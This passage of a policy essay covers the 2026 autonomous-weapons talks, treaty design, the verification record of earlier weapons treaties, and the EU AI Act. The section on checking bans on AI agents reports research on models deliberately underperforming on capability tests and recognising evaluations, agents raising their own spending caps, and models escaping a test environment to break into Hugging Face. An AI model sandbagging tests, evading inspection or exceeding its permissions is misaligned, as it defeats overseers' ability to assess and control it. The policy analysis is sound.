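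The positions of the United Kingdom and China were less clear. The British delegate wanted a mandate that would command broad support and preserve the consensus, but did not mention a treaty. China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mutually acceptable mandate. This language is friendlier than Russia's but does not commit China to anything.

France said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, though it would work with others on whatever could win consensus. It read the September report as confirming the division between prohibitions and regulations. France and Germany had already endorsed the rolling text as a basis for negotiations. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to one that combined binding and political commitments.

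In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a new protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes a plan for 25 days of talks in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed a slower version on 23 October, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The seven states' proposal listed no particular bans. Negotiators would have started from the September elements, so even under this ambitious plan they would have had to win back the provisions that the expert group had just lost.

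### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A clear majority initially backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

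Løvold followed the wording of the mandate through the last days:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | All the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed |
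| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would follow only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding" parts | The result might be only partly binding |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force was now entirely open |
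| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation and the two tiers were gone |

Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates also said privately that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Whether or not this was true, it is an effective position in a consensus forum. The majority kept offering weaker wording to a delegation that said it had no authority to accept the main point, and each offer became the starting point for the next round.

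Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement", and the political theorist Elke Schwarz called it a "damp squib". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the result as a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

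The Swiss view is defensible if the comparison is with the previous mandate. In 2023 states told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now it may draft the instrument itself. The new mandate also leaves a binding protocol possible. But the critics are right that the United States and Russia can each still block a protocol, and that affects the outcome most.

The expert group will work under the new mandate in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States haven't decided whether the text will contain any bans or what happens if 2028 ends without agreement. Because consensus applies throughout, any one state can block the text, its legal form or an extension of the talks.

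A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, but a state may still try to block one because a widely accepted treaty can shape what courts, allies and arms buyers regard as acceptable, even in countries that never sign it. Turkey's statement about customary law and India's remark about stigma suggest this explanation.

### Routes around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW provides one way around a veto. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the required majority at 65 parties. Panama told the preparatory meeting that Article 8 was worth exploring and that Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had mentioned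 it in a joint paper.

By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. If all of them agreed to an Article 8 proposal, it would pass with one vote to spare. But they had endorsed a stronger text than the one adopted in September, and some might support negotiations without wanting to force them on the United States and Russia. The 98 states counted at the review conference suggest wider potential support, though that figure includes governments that were only open to the idea.

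Article 8 also does not settle how the conference would take decisions. It provides for the conference to agree on protocols with the full participation of the states represented, so states could still dispute whether to vote or seek consensus. If they chose consensus, any one state could again block a protocol.

The other way to avoid the veto is a separate treaty among willing states, as happened with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. These states could negotiate it at their own conference or ask the General Assembly to start the process. The sponsors could choose majority voting from the outset and write a stronger text that includes the ban on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots says that the forum matters less than starting, and that states which still value international law should go ahead even if others refuse.

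South Africa wants negotiations too, but in September it cautioned against moving them outside the CCW, arguing that competing forums could deepen the divisions. South Korea similarly argued for keeping all the major states in one process. Their concern is serious because, if the main producers stay out, the treaty will not govern the weapons they build, and negotiators will lose much of the military and technical knowledge needed to write workable rules. A treaty without Russia would not bind one of the two armies in Ukraine, where Løvold notes reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons.

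A majority of states can create a treaty but can't make the others join it, as the nuclear ban treaty shows. The General Assembly voted to open the negotiations, and the treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

Even so, a treaty among willing states on autonomous weapons would probably be better than two more years of falling ambition in the CCW. Its members could forbid their own forces to use the banned weapons, refuse to make or transfer parts for them, and try to persuade other states to join. They would have to acknowledge that the treaty restrains producers only indirectly. The threat of such a treaty might also help negotiations within the CCW, because opponents could no longer be sure that blocking a text there would prevent one from being adopted elsewhere.

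### A forum for limits on AI agents

A few companies, most of them in the United States or China, build the leading general AI systems. If those two countries stayed out, a treaty on AI agents could have 150 parties and still miss nearly all the developers whose systems most worry its drafters.

The UN already has a forum for civilian AI that is open to every member state. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Countries that build no advanced AI can use it to describe the harms that concern them. The chairs produce a summary of the discussion, but the Dialogue was not set up to negotiate binding limits.

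Talks between the United States and China have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9. The United States, under a different president, voted against it. Governments often object to parts of a resolution other than its central idea, so a no vote doesn't necessarily mean they reject that idea. A narrow statement between two leaders can avoid many of those side issues, but it can lapse when one of them leaves office, and it gives the rest of the world no say.

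Talks among fewer states make consensus easier only if the participants are reasonably willing. If ten states each have a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a clause, they will reach consensus on it about 90 per cent of the time. But a group of the main producers contains the states with the most to give up. If ten such states each have a 20 per cent chance of objecting, they will reach consensus only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

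The banned tier and the regulated tier may need different forums. Willing states could impose many of the regulated tier's conditions without the producers' governments, because AI companies want customers abroad. If the country where the medical clinic operates requires spending caps and a working shutdown command, a foreign company has to provide them to sell its agent there. Campaigners for weapons treaties have less of this leverage, since an arms maker's best customer is often its own army. An AI company could still withdraw from a small market or make a special version for it, so the coalition would need to include enough large economies to make compliance worthwhile.

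Restricting market access would do much less to enforce the ban. An agent that can copy itself to other people's computers could spread to countries where no one sells it. A developer could also run a banned agent on its own premises without offering it to the public. The ban therefore needs the participation of the governments with authority over the leading developers, and probably also of those that host the largest data centres.

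Separating the tiers would also keep a deadlock over the ban from holding up the conditions, but governments could no longer trade a concession on one tier for a concession on the other.

For the ban, the drafter could borrow a rule from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only once at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals in 1986, had joined. An AI treaty could use the share of computing capacity for advanced AI that lies within each state's territory. If the treaty needs states with a combined share q before it takes effect, a state with share s can prevent this by staying out whenever:

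s > 1 − q

Suppose five states have 60, 25, 8, 4 and 3 per cent of the capacity. With a threshold of 80 per cent, either of the first two can prevent the treaty from taking effect on its own, but the other three cannot, even together. With a threshold of 70 per cent, only the first can do so on its own.

This rule also reassures producers, because none is bound until most of its competitors are. It gives the power to block only to states whose absence would defeat the agreement's purpose, whereas a consensus rule gives it to every participant. But no voting rule can make a producer accept a limit it does not want. This one would not have saved the weapons mandate in November, since the two main opponents would presumably have kept their vetoes under any rule weighted by military production.

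The drafter also needs a separate rule for changing the treaty later. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties that cannot reach consensus on tighter schedules for chemicals already covered can adopt them by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting. The change then binds all parties, including those that voted no. For AI agents, governments could require consensus to add a new ban but let a similar majority update the tests and thresholds that determine which agents fall under an existing one. Producers would want protection against a majority that used a "technical" update to widen the ban, so the treaty would have to list exactly what the majority may change.

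Finally, the treaty should set out what happens if talks fail. In the CCW, failure leaves the existing law in place, which suits the states that oppose new rules. For AI agents, governments could agree at the start that a temporary limit will apply until they agree on a permanent one, or that the last draft will go to a vote on a fixed date. Reluctant governments might refuse to join on those terms, but the drafter would at least learn this at the start of the talks instead of on the last day.

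## Checking compliance, and the record of earlier weapons treaties

The weapons drafts leave nearly all the checking to the government that owns the weapon. Its lawyers review the weapon before the army uses it, its commanders answer for each attack, and its investigators look into attacks that go wrong. Other governments learn whatever that government chooses to share.

### Reviews, accountability and investigations

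In a legal review, a state determines whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all of the ways an army might use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires the protocol's parties to carry out such reviews, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the expert group in March, but it does not require them to publish the results. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey are not parties. In the September debate on reviews, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to the United Nations transcript.

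The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS called for reviews in the "study, development, acquisition, or adoption" of a weapon. A lawyer who reviews an early design can ask the engineers to add an abort command. Once the weapon is finished, the lawyer can only approve or reject it, and rejecting it would mean the army had wasted its money.

The same paragraph encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. The British delegate particularly valued this because it could build confidence in other countries' standards. Australia has convened three expert meetings on legal reviews since 2023, and at the latest one officials described how their governments conduct these reviews. Such meetings can help a ministry that has never reviewed an autonomous weapon, but they are much less useful for checking compliance, since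 a government can describe an excellent procedure without revealing which weapons it approved or whether it ever rejected one.

Box V of the December text covers responsibility, and parts of it are firmer than the rest of the draft. States "must" ensure individual accountability, act to suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. Giving operators understandable controls, guidance and training is only a "should". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed these measures for operators, arguing that responsibility means little without meaningful human control, and that people need a working understanding of a weapon to control it.

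Suppose a munition hits an ambulance. The commander says the area was supposed to be clear, the operator says the screen showed a rocket launcher, and the manufacturer says the software worked as it had in tests. All three may be telling the truth, so an investigator needs the sensor data, the software version, the target profile and a record of the commands to find out what happened. Human Rights Watch noted that the final report no longer mentions traceability. An army may still keep such records, but it has a reason not to if it expects embarrassing results.

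Delegates also disagreed about who should investigate. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal" and ask only for effective mechanisms, and Ukraine argued that the duty does not belong exclusively to a state's internal jurisdiction. The chair, in den Bosch, moved in the opposite direction on 3 September, summarizing what appears to be the same clause as "without dictating or interfering in internal matters" (United Nations).

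The December text provides for no international inspection. When in den Bosch presented the final report to the preparatory meeting, the summary covered the definition, the law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention inspectors (United Nations). On Turkey's understanding, nobody has to share source code or training data, which would leave an inspector little to examine.

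### When an update changes the tier

Even an inspector with full access would struggle to tell which tier some weapons belong to. The ICRC's proposal would regulate a munition whose camera recognises tanks, but ban the same munition if it were loaded with a file of human shapes. The body, camera and warhead would stay the same, and a technician could make the change in minutes and undo it before the inspector's next visit.

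Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the software, which is a short string of characters computed from the code. Any change to the code changes the hash. By comparing hashes from two visits, inspectors can tell whether the software is the same without reading it, which partly answers Turkey's concern about secrecy. But the comparison doesn't show what the army loaded between the visits. If the hash has changed, somebody has to test the new version to find out whether the update corrected a map or added a new kind of target.

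Without a clause on reviewing modified weapons, a state could review a weapon once and then change it substantially. Ukraine defended the draft clause as a safeguard separate from the review of new weapons, and the United Kingdom suggested the term "material impact" because military lawyers already use it. The loose networks that Sari described for EJIL: Talk! are even harder to review, because a reviewer may have no fixed combination of parts to test.

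AI developers update their products far more often than arms manufacturers do. If a company changes its agent every two weeks and a thorough test takes 13 weeks, customers will be using an agent six versions newer than the one tested by the time the results arrive. The rules could let regulators approve a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices that use AI. A company could then correct its agent's spelling without a new test, but would need one if it retrained the model, connected it to new tools or let it act without approval.

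### What earlier treaties checked

Four weapons treaties offer evidence on how bans and conditions hold up with different amounts of checking. Three of them have no routine inspections.

| Treaty | Parties | Rule | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II to the CCW (1996) | Just over 100 | Bans mines that detectors cannot find, and sets conditions on others | Annual reports and meetings |
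| Protocol IV to the CCW (1995) | About 110 | Bans lasers designed to blind permanently | None |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | 166 in mid-2025, before five withdrawals | Bans all anti-personnel mines | Annual reports, and fact-finding missions if the parties agree |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Bans toxic chemicals held for hostile purposes | Declarations and international inspections |

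Amended Protocol II is the closest precedent for the two-tier approach, and its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. It requires anti-personnel mines to give a detector at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron. Those scattered from aircraft or by artillery must also self-destruct, with a back-up that disables any that fail. At most one in ten may remain unexploded after 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Armies may place mines without these features only in marked areas that soldiers monitor and fence off from civilians.

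A tester can easily check the 8 grams, but someone would have to test a large sample to confirm the limit of 10 working mines, and visit the minefield to confirm that the fences are still standing. The protocol gives outsiders no right to do either. India and Pakistan laid huge minefields along their border after a crisis in December 2001, and mines there killed and injured civilians. Russia, a party since 2005, has mined large parts of Ukraine. These cases show that membership does not stop a state from using mines on a large scale, but not whether the conditions made the minefields less deadly.

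Protocol IV has a better record. States adopted it in October 1995, when the United States and China had both developed lasers that could damage eyes but no army had fielded them widely. It prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and no army is known to have used such weapons on any scale in war since. The protocol seems to have worked without any checking, but armies may have had little interest in these lasers anyway. The US defence department had renounced them a month before states adopted the protocol, and armies have many other ways to disable soldiers.

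The word "designed" also left room for related equipment. Armies still use lasers to measure distances and to dazzle people temporarily, and a dazzler can cause lasting injury if it is too powerful or too close. An inspector could measure a dazzler's power but could not easily prove what its designer had intended.

The Mine Ban Treaty came from governments that considered the restrictions in Amended Protocol II too weak. Its members gave up anti-personnel mines altogether and have destroyed more than 55 million from their stocks. A total ban is easier to check than conditions about fences and timers, because any mine in a member's warehouse after the deadline is a violation, apart from a small number kept for training. Members report each year, and campaigners publish their own findings about use, production and casualties. Members can send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect,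 but they have never done so.

In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not provide for. Better inspections would not have kept the five in, since they left openly and for military reasons. All five remain bound by Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so their mines still have to be detectable and, in many cases, fenced. This is a good reason for drafters to write conditions that still apply if a state abandons the ban.

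The mine ban's effect on behaviour is harder to judge. Many of the states that joined had little need for mines, while those that expected to need them, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, stayed out. Exports nearly ceased and many non-members stopped production, which suggests the treaty had some influence on states outside it. But public disgust at mines was growing before the treaty and helped to produce it, so that disgust may explain part of the change.

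### Lists and inspectors in the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers materials that also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The convention therefore counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in a type and quantity that fits that purpose.

Purpose is hard to inspect, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide inspections. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. A plant that handles more than one tonne a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, must declare this, and one that handles more than ten tonnes is open to inspection. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, and its thresholds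 are higher.

The lists guide inspections but do not limit which chemicals are banned. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not yet include. The convention already prohibited using it as a weapon because of its purpose, and in 2019 the parties added Novichoks to Schedule 1 so that the rules on declarations and inspections would cover them too. If the convention had banned only the listed chemicals, it would not have covered the Salisbury attack.

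Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. No other treaty described here comes close to this level of verification. Yet Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, kept some chemical weapons after declaring about 1,300 tonnes and giving them up for destruction. A joint investigation by the organisation and the UN concluded that Syria used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in the UN Security Council. The inspections had not exposed everything Syria kept, and identifying the attacker did not lead to a penalty that stopped later attacks.

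The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for regulating general AI, because it covers a civilian industry and combines a broad ban with closer checks on a smaller part of that industry. But it is not proof that similar checks would work for software. Chemists can sample a tank, and a government that wants a secret arsenal has to make and store tonnes of material, whereas a developer can copy a model to another building in hours. When inspectors visit a site on suspicion of a violation, the convention also lets the host country protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, which would leave inspectors of AI systems with nothing to inspect.

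### Checking a ban on AI agents

Inspectors could start with large computing sites, because they are difficult to hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and a developer wants to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations and the developer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

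If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized town. Electricity companies, chip sellers and satellite images can help a regulator find the site, but they cannot show whether its chips are training an agent, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out more. Chips would occasionally save a compact record of the model they were working on, and the developer would have to show that these records matched the training it had declared. Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a site were working on an undeclared run, and each chip's record would reveal this, a random check of 44 would find at least one with a probability of:

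1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99 per cent

But the inspectors would have to know about all the chips, and a developer could move its secret run to a site they don't know about. Hiding a run this way gets easier as training becomes more efficient. Compute records are therefore best used like the chemical schedules, to decide which developers to examine more closely. The ban itself should be defined by what an agent can do.

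Somebody has to test an agent to learn what it can do. If the law bans agents that can copy themselves to computers outside their operator's control, testers could build a closed network with realistic security weaknesses and see whether the agent spreads. For a ban on agents that nobody can stop, inspectors could start many copies and watch the operator try to shut them all down. The tests have to happen before release and before the developer uses the agent widely in-house.

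It is much easier to prove by testing that an agent belongs in the banned tier than to prove that it doesn't. If an agent copies itself across the test network, it has that ability, even if its developer denies it. Failing to copy itself doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because it may have lacked a necessary tool or deliberately underperformed.

Researchers have observed models deliberately doing badly on tests. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents stating that a score above 50 per cent would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when it had no such reason to do badly. Any law that bans agents above a certain score creates a similar incentive. The researchers planted the documents,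 so the experiment shows that a model can underperform deliberately but not how often one would in a real inspection.

Models are also fairly good at recognising tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they can presumably spot tests more easily. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. But in the o3 experiment, longer training made the model side more often with its grader, and the two findings together make a clean test result hard to trust.

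Testers can partly overcome this if they are allowed to train the model as well as question it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) taught models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a small number of good answers was often enough to restore the hidden skill without the password, though a model that resisted training better than these did might be harder to expose. An inspector who can only send the model questions cannot use this method, so the law would have to give inspectors secure access to the model's weights. Developers will resist that at least as strongly as Turkey resisted sharing source code.

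### Checking conditions on use

Compliance with conditions such as spending caps and approval points depends on what happens after release, so a regulator needs records of use. A log for the medical clinic's agent would contain the agent's instructions, each action it took, its permissions at the time and the name of anyone who approved a payment. For checking compliance, traceability should stay separate from explainability, although the United Kingdom suggested merging it into explainability in the weapons talks because the two are closely related. A log can show that the agent paid €25,000 despite a €20,000 cap even if nobody can explain why.

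The clinic's agent should not be able to edit its own log, and neither should the clinic, which might want to hide a breach. The bank also keeps a record of payments, which an inspector can compare with the log. For actions inside the clinic's own systems, the software could send a hash of each day's log to an outside body. The hash would reveal nothing about patients, but the outside body could later use it to check whether anyone had altered the log.

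Inspectors can check logs by sampling. If an agent breaks a condition in 1 per cent of its runs, a random sample of 300 runs has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one breach (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling works well for conditions, because a regulator can fine a company with too many breaches and order it to improve, but it works badly for a ban. If an agent copies itself across the internet in one run in a million, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it, and the damage may already have been done.

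A regulator can use logs to check whether people followed the rules, but serious harm can occur without any breach, so it also needs incident reports. These depend on someone noticing the harm and being willing to report it. Aviation has a useful precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish them. The aviation regulator also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a clinic that promptly reported an accidental deletion, while leaving it open to prosecution if it concealed one.

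A company that files 50 reports may simply be more honest than one that files none, so the details of the reports are more useful than their number. If several customers report that a model's agents have raised their own spending caps, the regulator has a reason to test that model again, and possibly to move it from the regulated tier to the banned one. This kind of checking largely fails for models with published weights, because anyone running one privately can switch off the logs and report nothing. For those models, regulators have to rely mostly on tests done before publication.

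## AI laws and proposals that already combine bans with regulation

The European Union's AI Act already combines bans with regulation and, unlike the weapons texts, lets regulators fine those who break it. It came into force in August 2024, and its rules are taking effect in stages. Several campaigners and researchers want governments to go further and ban some AI systems for what they can do, whatever their owners use them for.

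### The EU AI Act

Article 5 contains the bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine forbidden practices:

1. manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways;
2. exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways;
3. social scoring;
4. predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
5. scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
6. recognising emotions in workplaces and schools;
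7. using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics;
8. identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, for law enforcement;
9. generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Some of these bans have exceptions. The police, for example, may use real-time identification to look for a kidnapping victim.

The act also sets conditions on "high-risk" systems. Article 6 applies this label to AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as surgical robots, and to AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

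General-purpose models have separate rules. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period.

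In July 2026 the EU amended the act, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation, gives the new dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
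| Ninth ban | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, originally August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, originally August 2027 |

The EU AI Act's bans took effect long before most of its conditions on permitted uses. Employers already may not use AI to read workers' emotions, but until December 2027 the act's high-risk rules will not apply to software that rejects job applicants.

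### Why the bans don't cover dangerous agents

Most of the bans depend on what someone does with a system. An office manager may not use a camera that reads employees' emotions, but a shop that puts up a notice may use the same camera to match advertisements to customers' moods. The shop example comes from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

General agents get the same treatment. Few duties apply to an agent that books holidays, but if its owner uses it to sort job applications, it becomes a high-risk system and the owner takes on the supplier's duties. The original developer must provide information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer can therefore avoid helping the owner meet those duties by adding one line to its terms of sale, even though it has most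 of the knowledge needed to meet them.

The list of banned practices in Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not mention agents that can copy themselves to other people's computers or agents that nobody can stop. The rules on systemic risk may cover the underlying model, and the Commission can order the model's developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission could in effect ban dangerous models one at a time this way, but it would have to discover each danger first. With a ban written in advance, developers would know what not to build.

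The ninth ban comes closer to a rule about capability. Under the new Article 5(1a), a company may not sell an image generator intended to make the forbidden images. It also may not sell one that was intended for something else if two conditions are met:

- the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification;
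- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them.

A customer breaks the ban only by using the system to make such images. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which explain the law's aims, add that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images. A developer may therefore keep that ability if it adds good enough safeguards, such as filters and training the model to refuse.

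This prohibition is a useful compromise between a use limit and a capability limit. It does not require proof that the developer meant harm, and it does not restrict ordinary uses of image generators. It also resembles the effects test, since it depends on what a developer can foresee and prevent. EU lawmakers adopted it two months before the weapons negotiators reportedly dropped their own prohibition based on foreseeable effects. It is easier to apply to images than to agents, because a tester can see whether a picture is forbidden but may have to run an agent for weeks in a realistic network before it does anything wrong.

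The timing of the act's rules leaves another gap. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore build an agent that copies itself, as long as the agent stays there. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects that the act restricts the deployment of extremely capable AI in the EU but does not prevent anyone from developing it.

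### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff the week before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

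The office had an early test in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The incident shows the weakness of rules that apply mainly once a system is released, because an agent can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

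The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

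The AI Office and national authorities share responsibility for supervising agents. Under the July amendments, the AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Its officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. If the company resists, daily penalties can reach 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. National authorities generally supervise agents that a firm has built with a model bought from another company. Many of these authorities were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact (Yicai).

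Four months is too short to judge the act, but it already gives an outside body the legal right to demand answers after an incident, which the weapons drafts do not provide for.

### Uses by armies and security services

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU reasoned that member states are responsible for their own security and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. It therefore left autonomous weapons to talks like those in the CCW.

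The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a developer that sells the same general agent to hospitals and a defence ministry must still follow the act. A version that the ministry commissions only for military use is exempt, but the act applies if the ministry lends it to the police for use against ordinary crime.

The Framework Convention on AI, a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a similar gap. It opened for signature in September 2024 and excludes matters of national defence. Members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not list banned uses, but calls on each member to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

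A CCW instrument based on the September elements would cover weapons in armed conflict. Even with all three in force, a state could use a general agent in several ways that none of them covers:

| A state's use of an agent | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | CCW instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy agency has it break into a foreign network in peacetime | Exempt | State may exempt it | Not covered |
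| A security service has it search citizens' messages for threats to the state | Exempt | State may exempt it | Not covered |
| An officer has it rank targets, then chooses one | Exempt | Exempt | Not covered |
| An army has it spread false news abroad | Exempt | Exempt | Not covered |
| Police have it assess evidence in a burglary | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An army has it select targets and fire at them in a war | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

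Other law still applies to the first four uses. Human rights law limits surveillance, for instance, and humanitarian law governs the officer's attack. But neither has specific rules on testing the agent, limiting its permissions or ensuring it can be shut down. A wartime cyberattack on a power station is harder to classify because it could kill hospital patients, so lawyers would have to argue over whether the agent and its software amount to a weapon.

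Suppliers sometimes set limits of their own. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War, for example, ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the company refused to lift those limits, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international bans. Such a refusal can matter, but a government can look for another supplier or build its own system. This is the main reason to include state uses in rules on agents, though governments will resist that more than any rule for companies.

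### Proposals to ban capabilities

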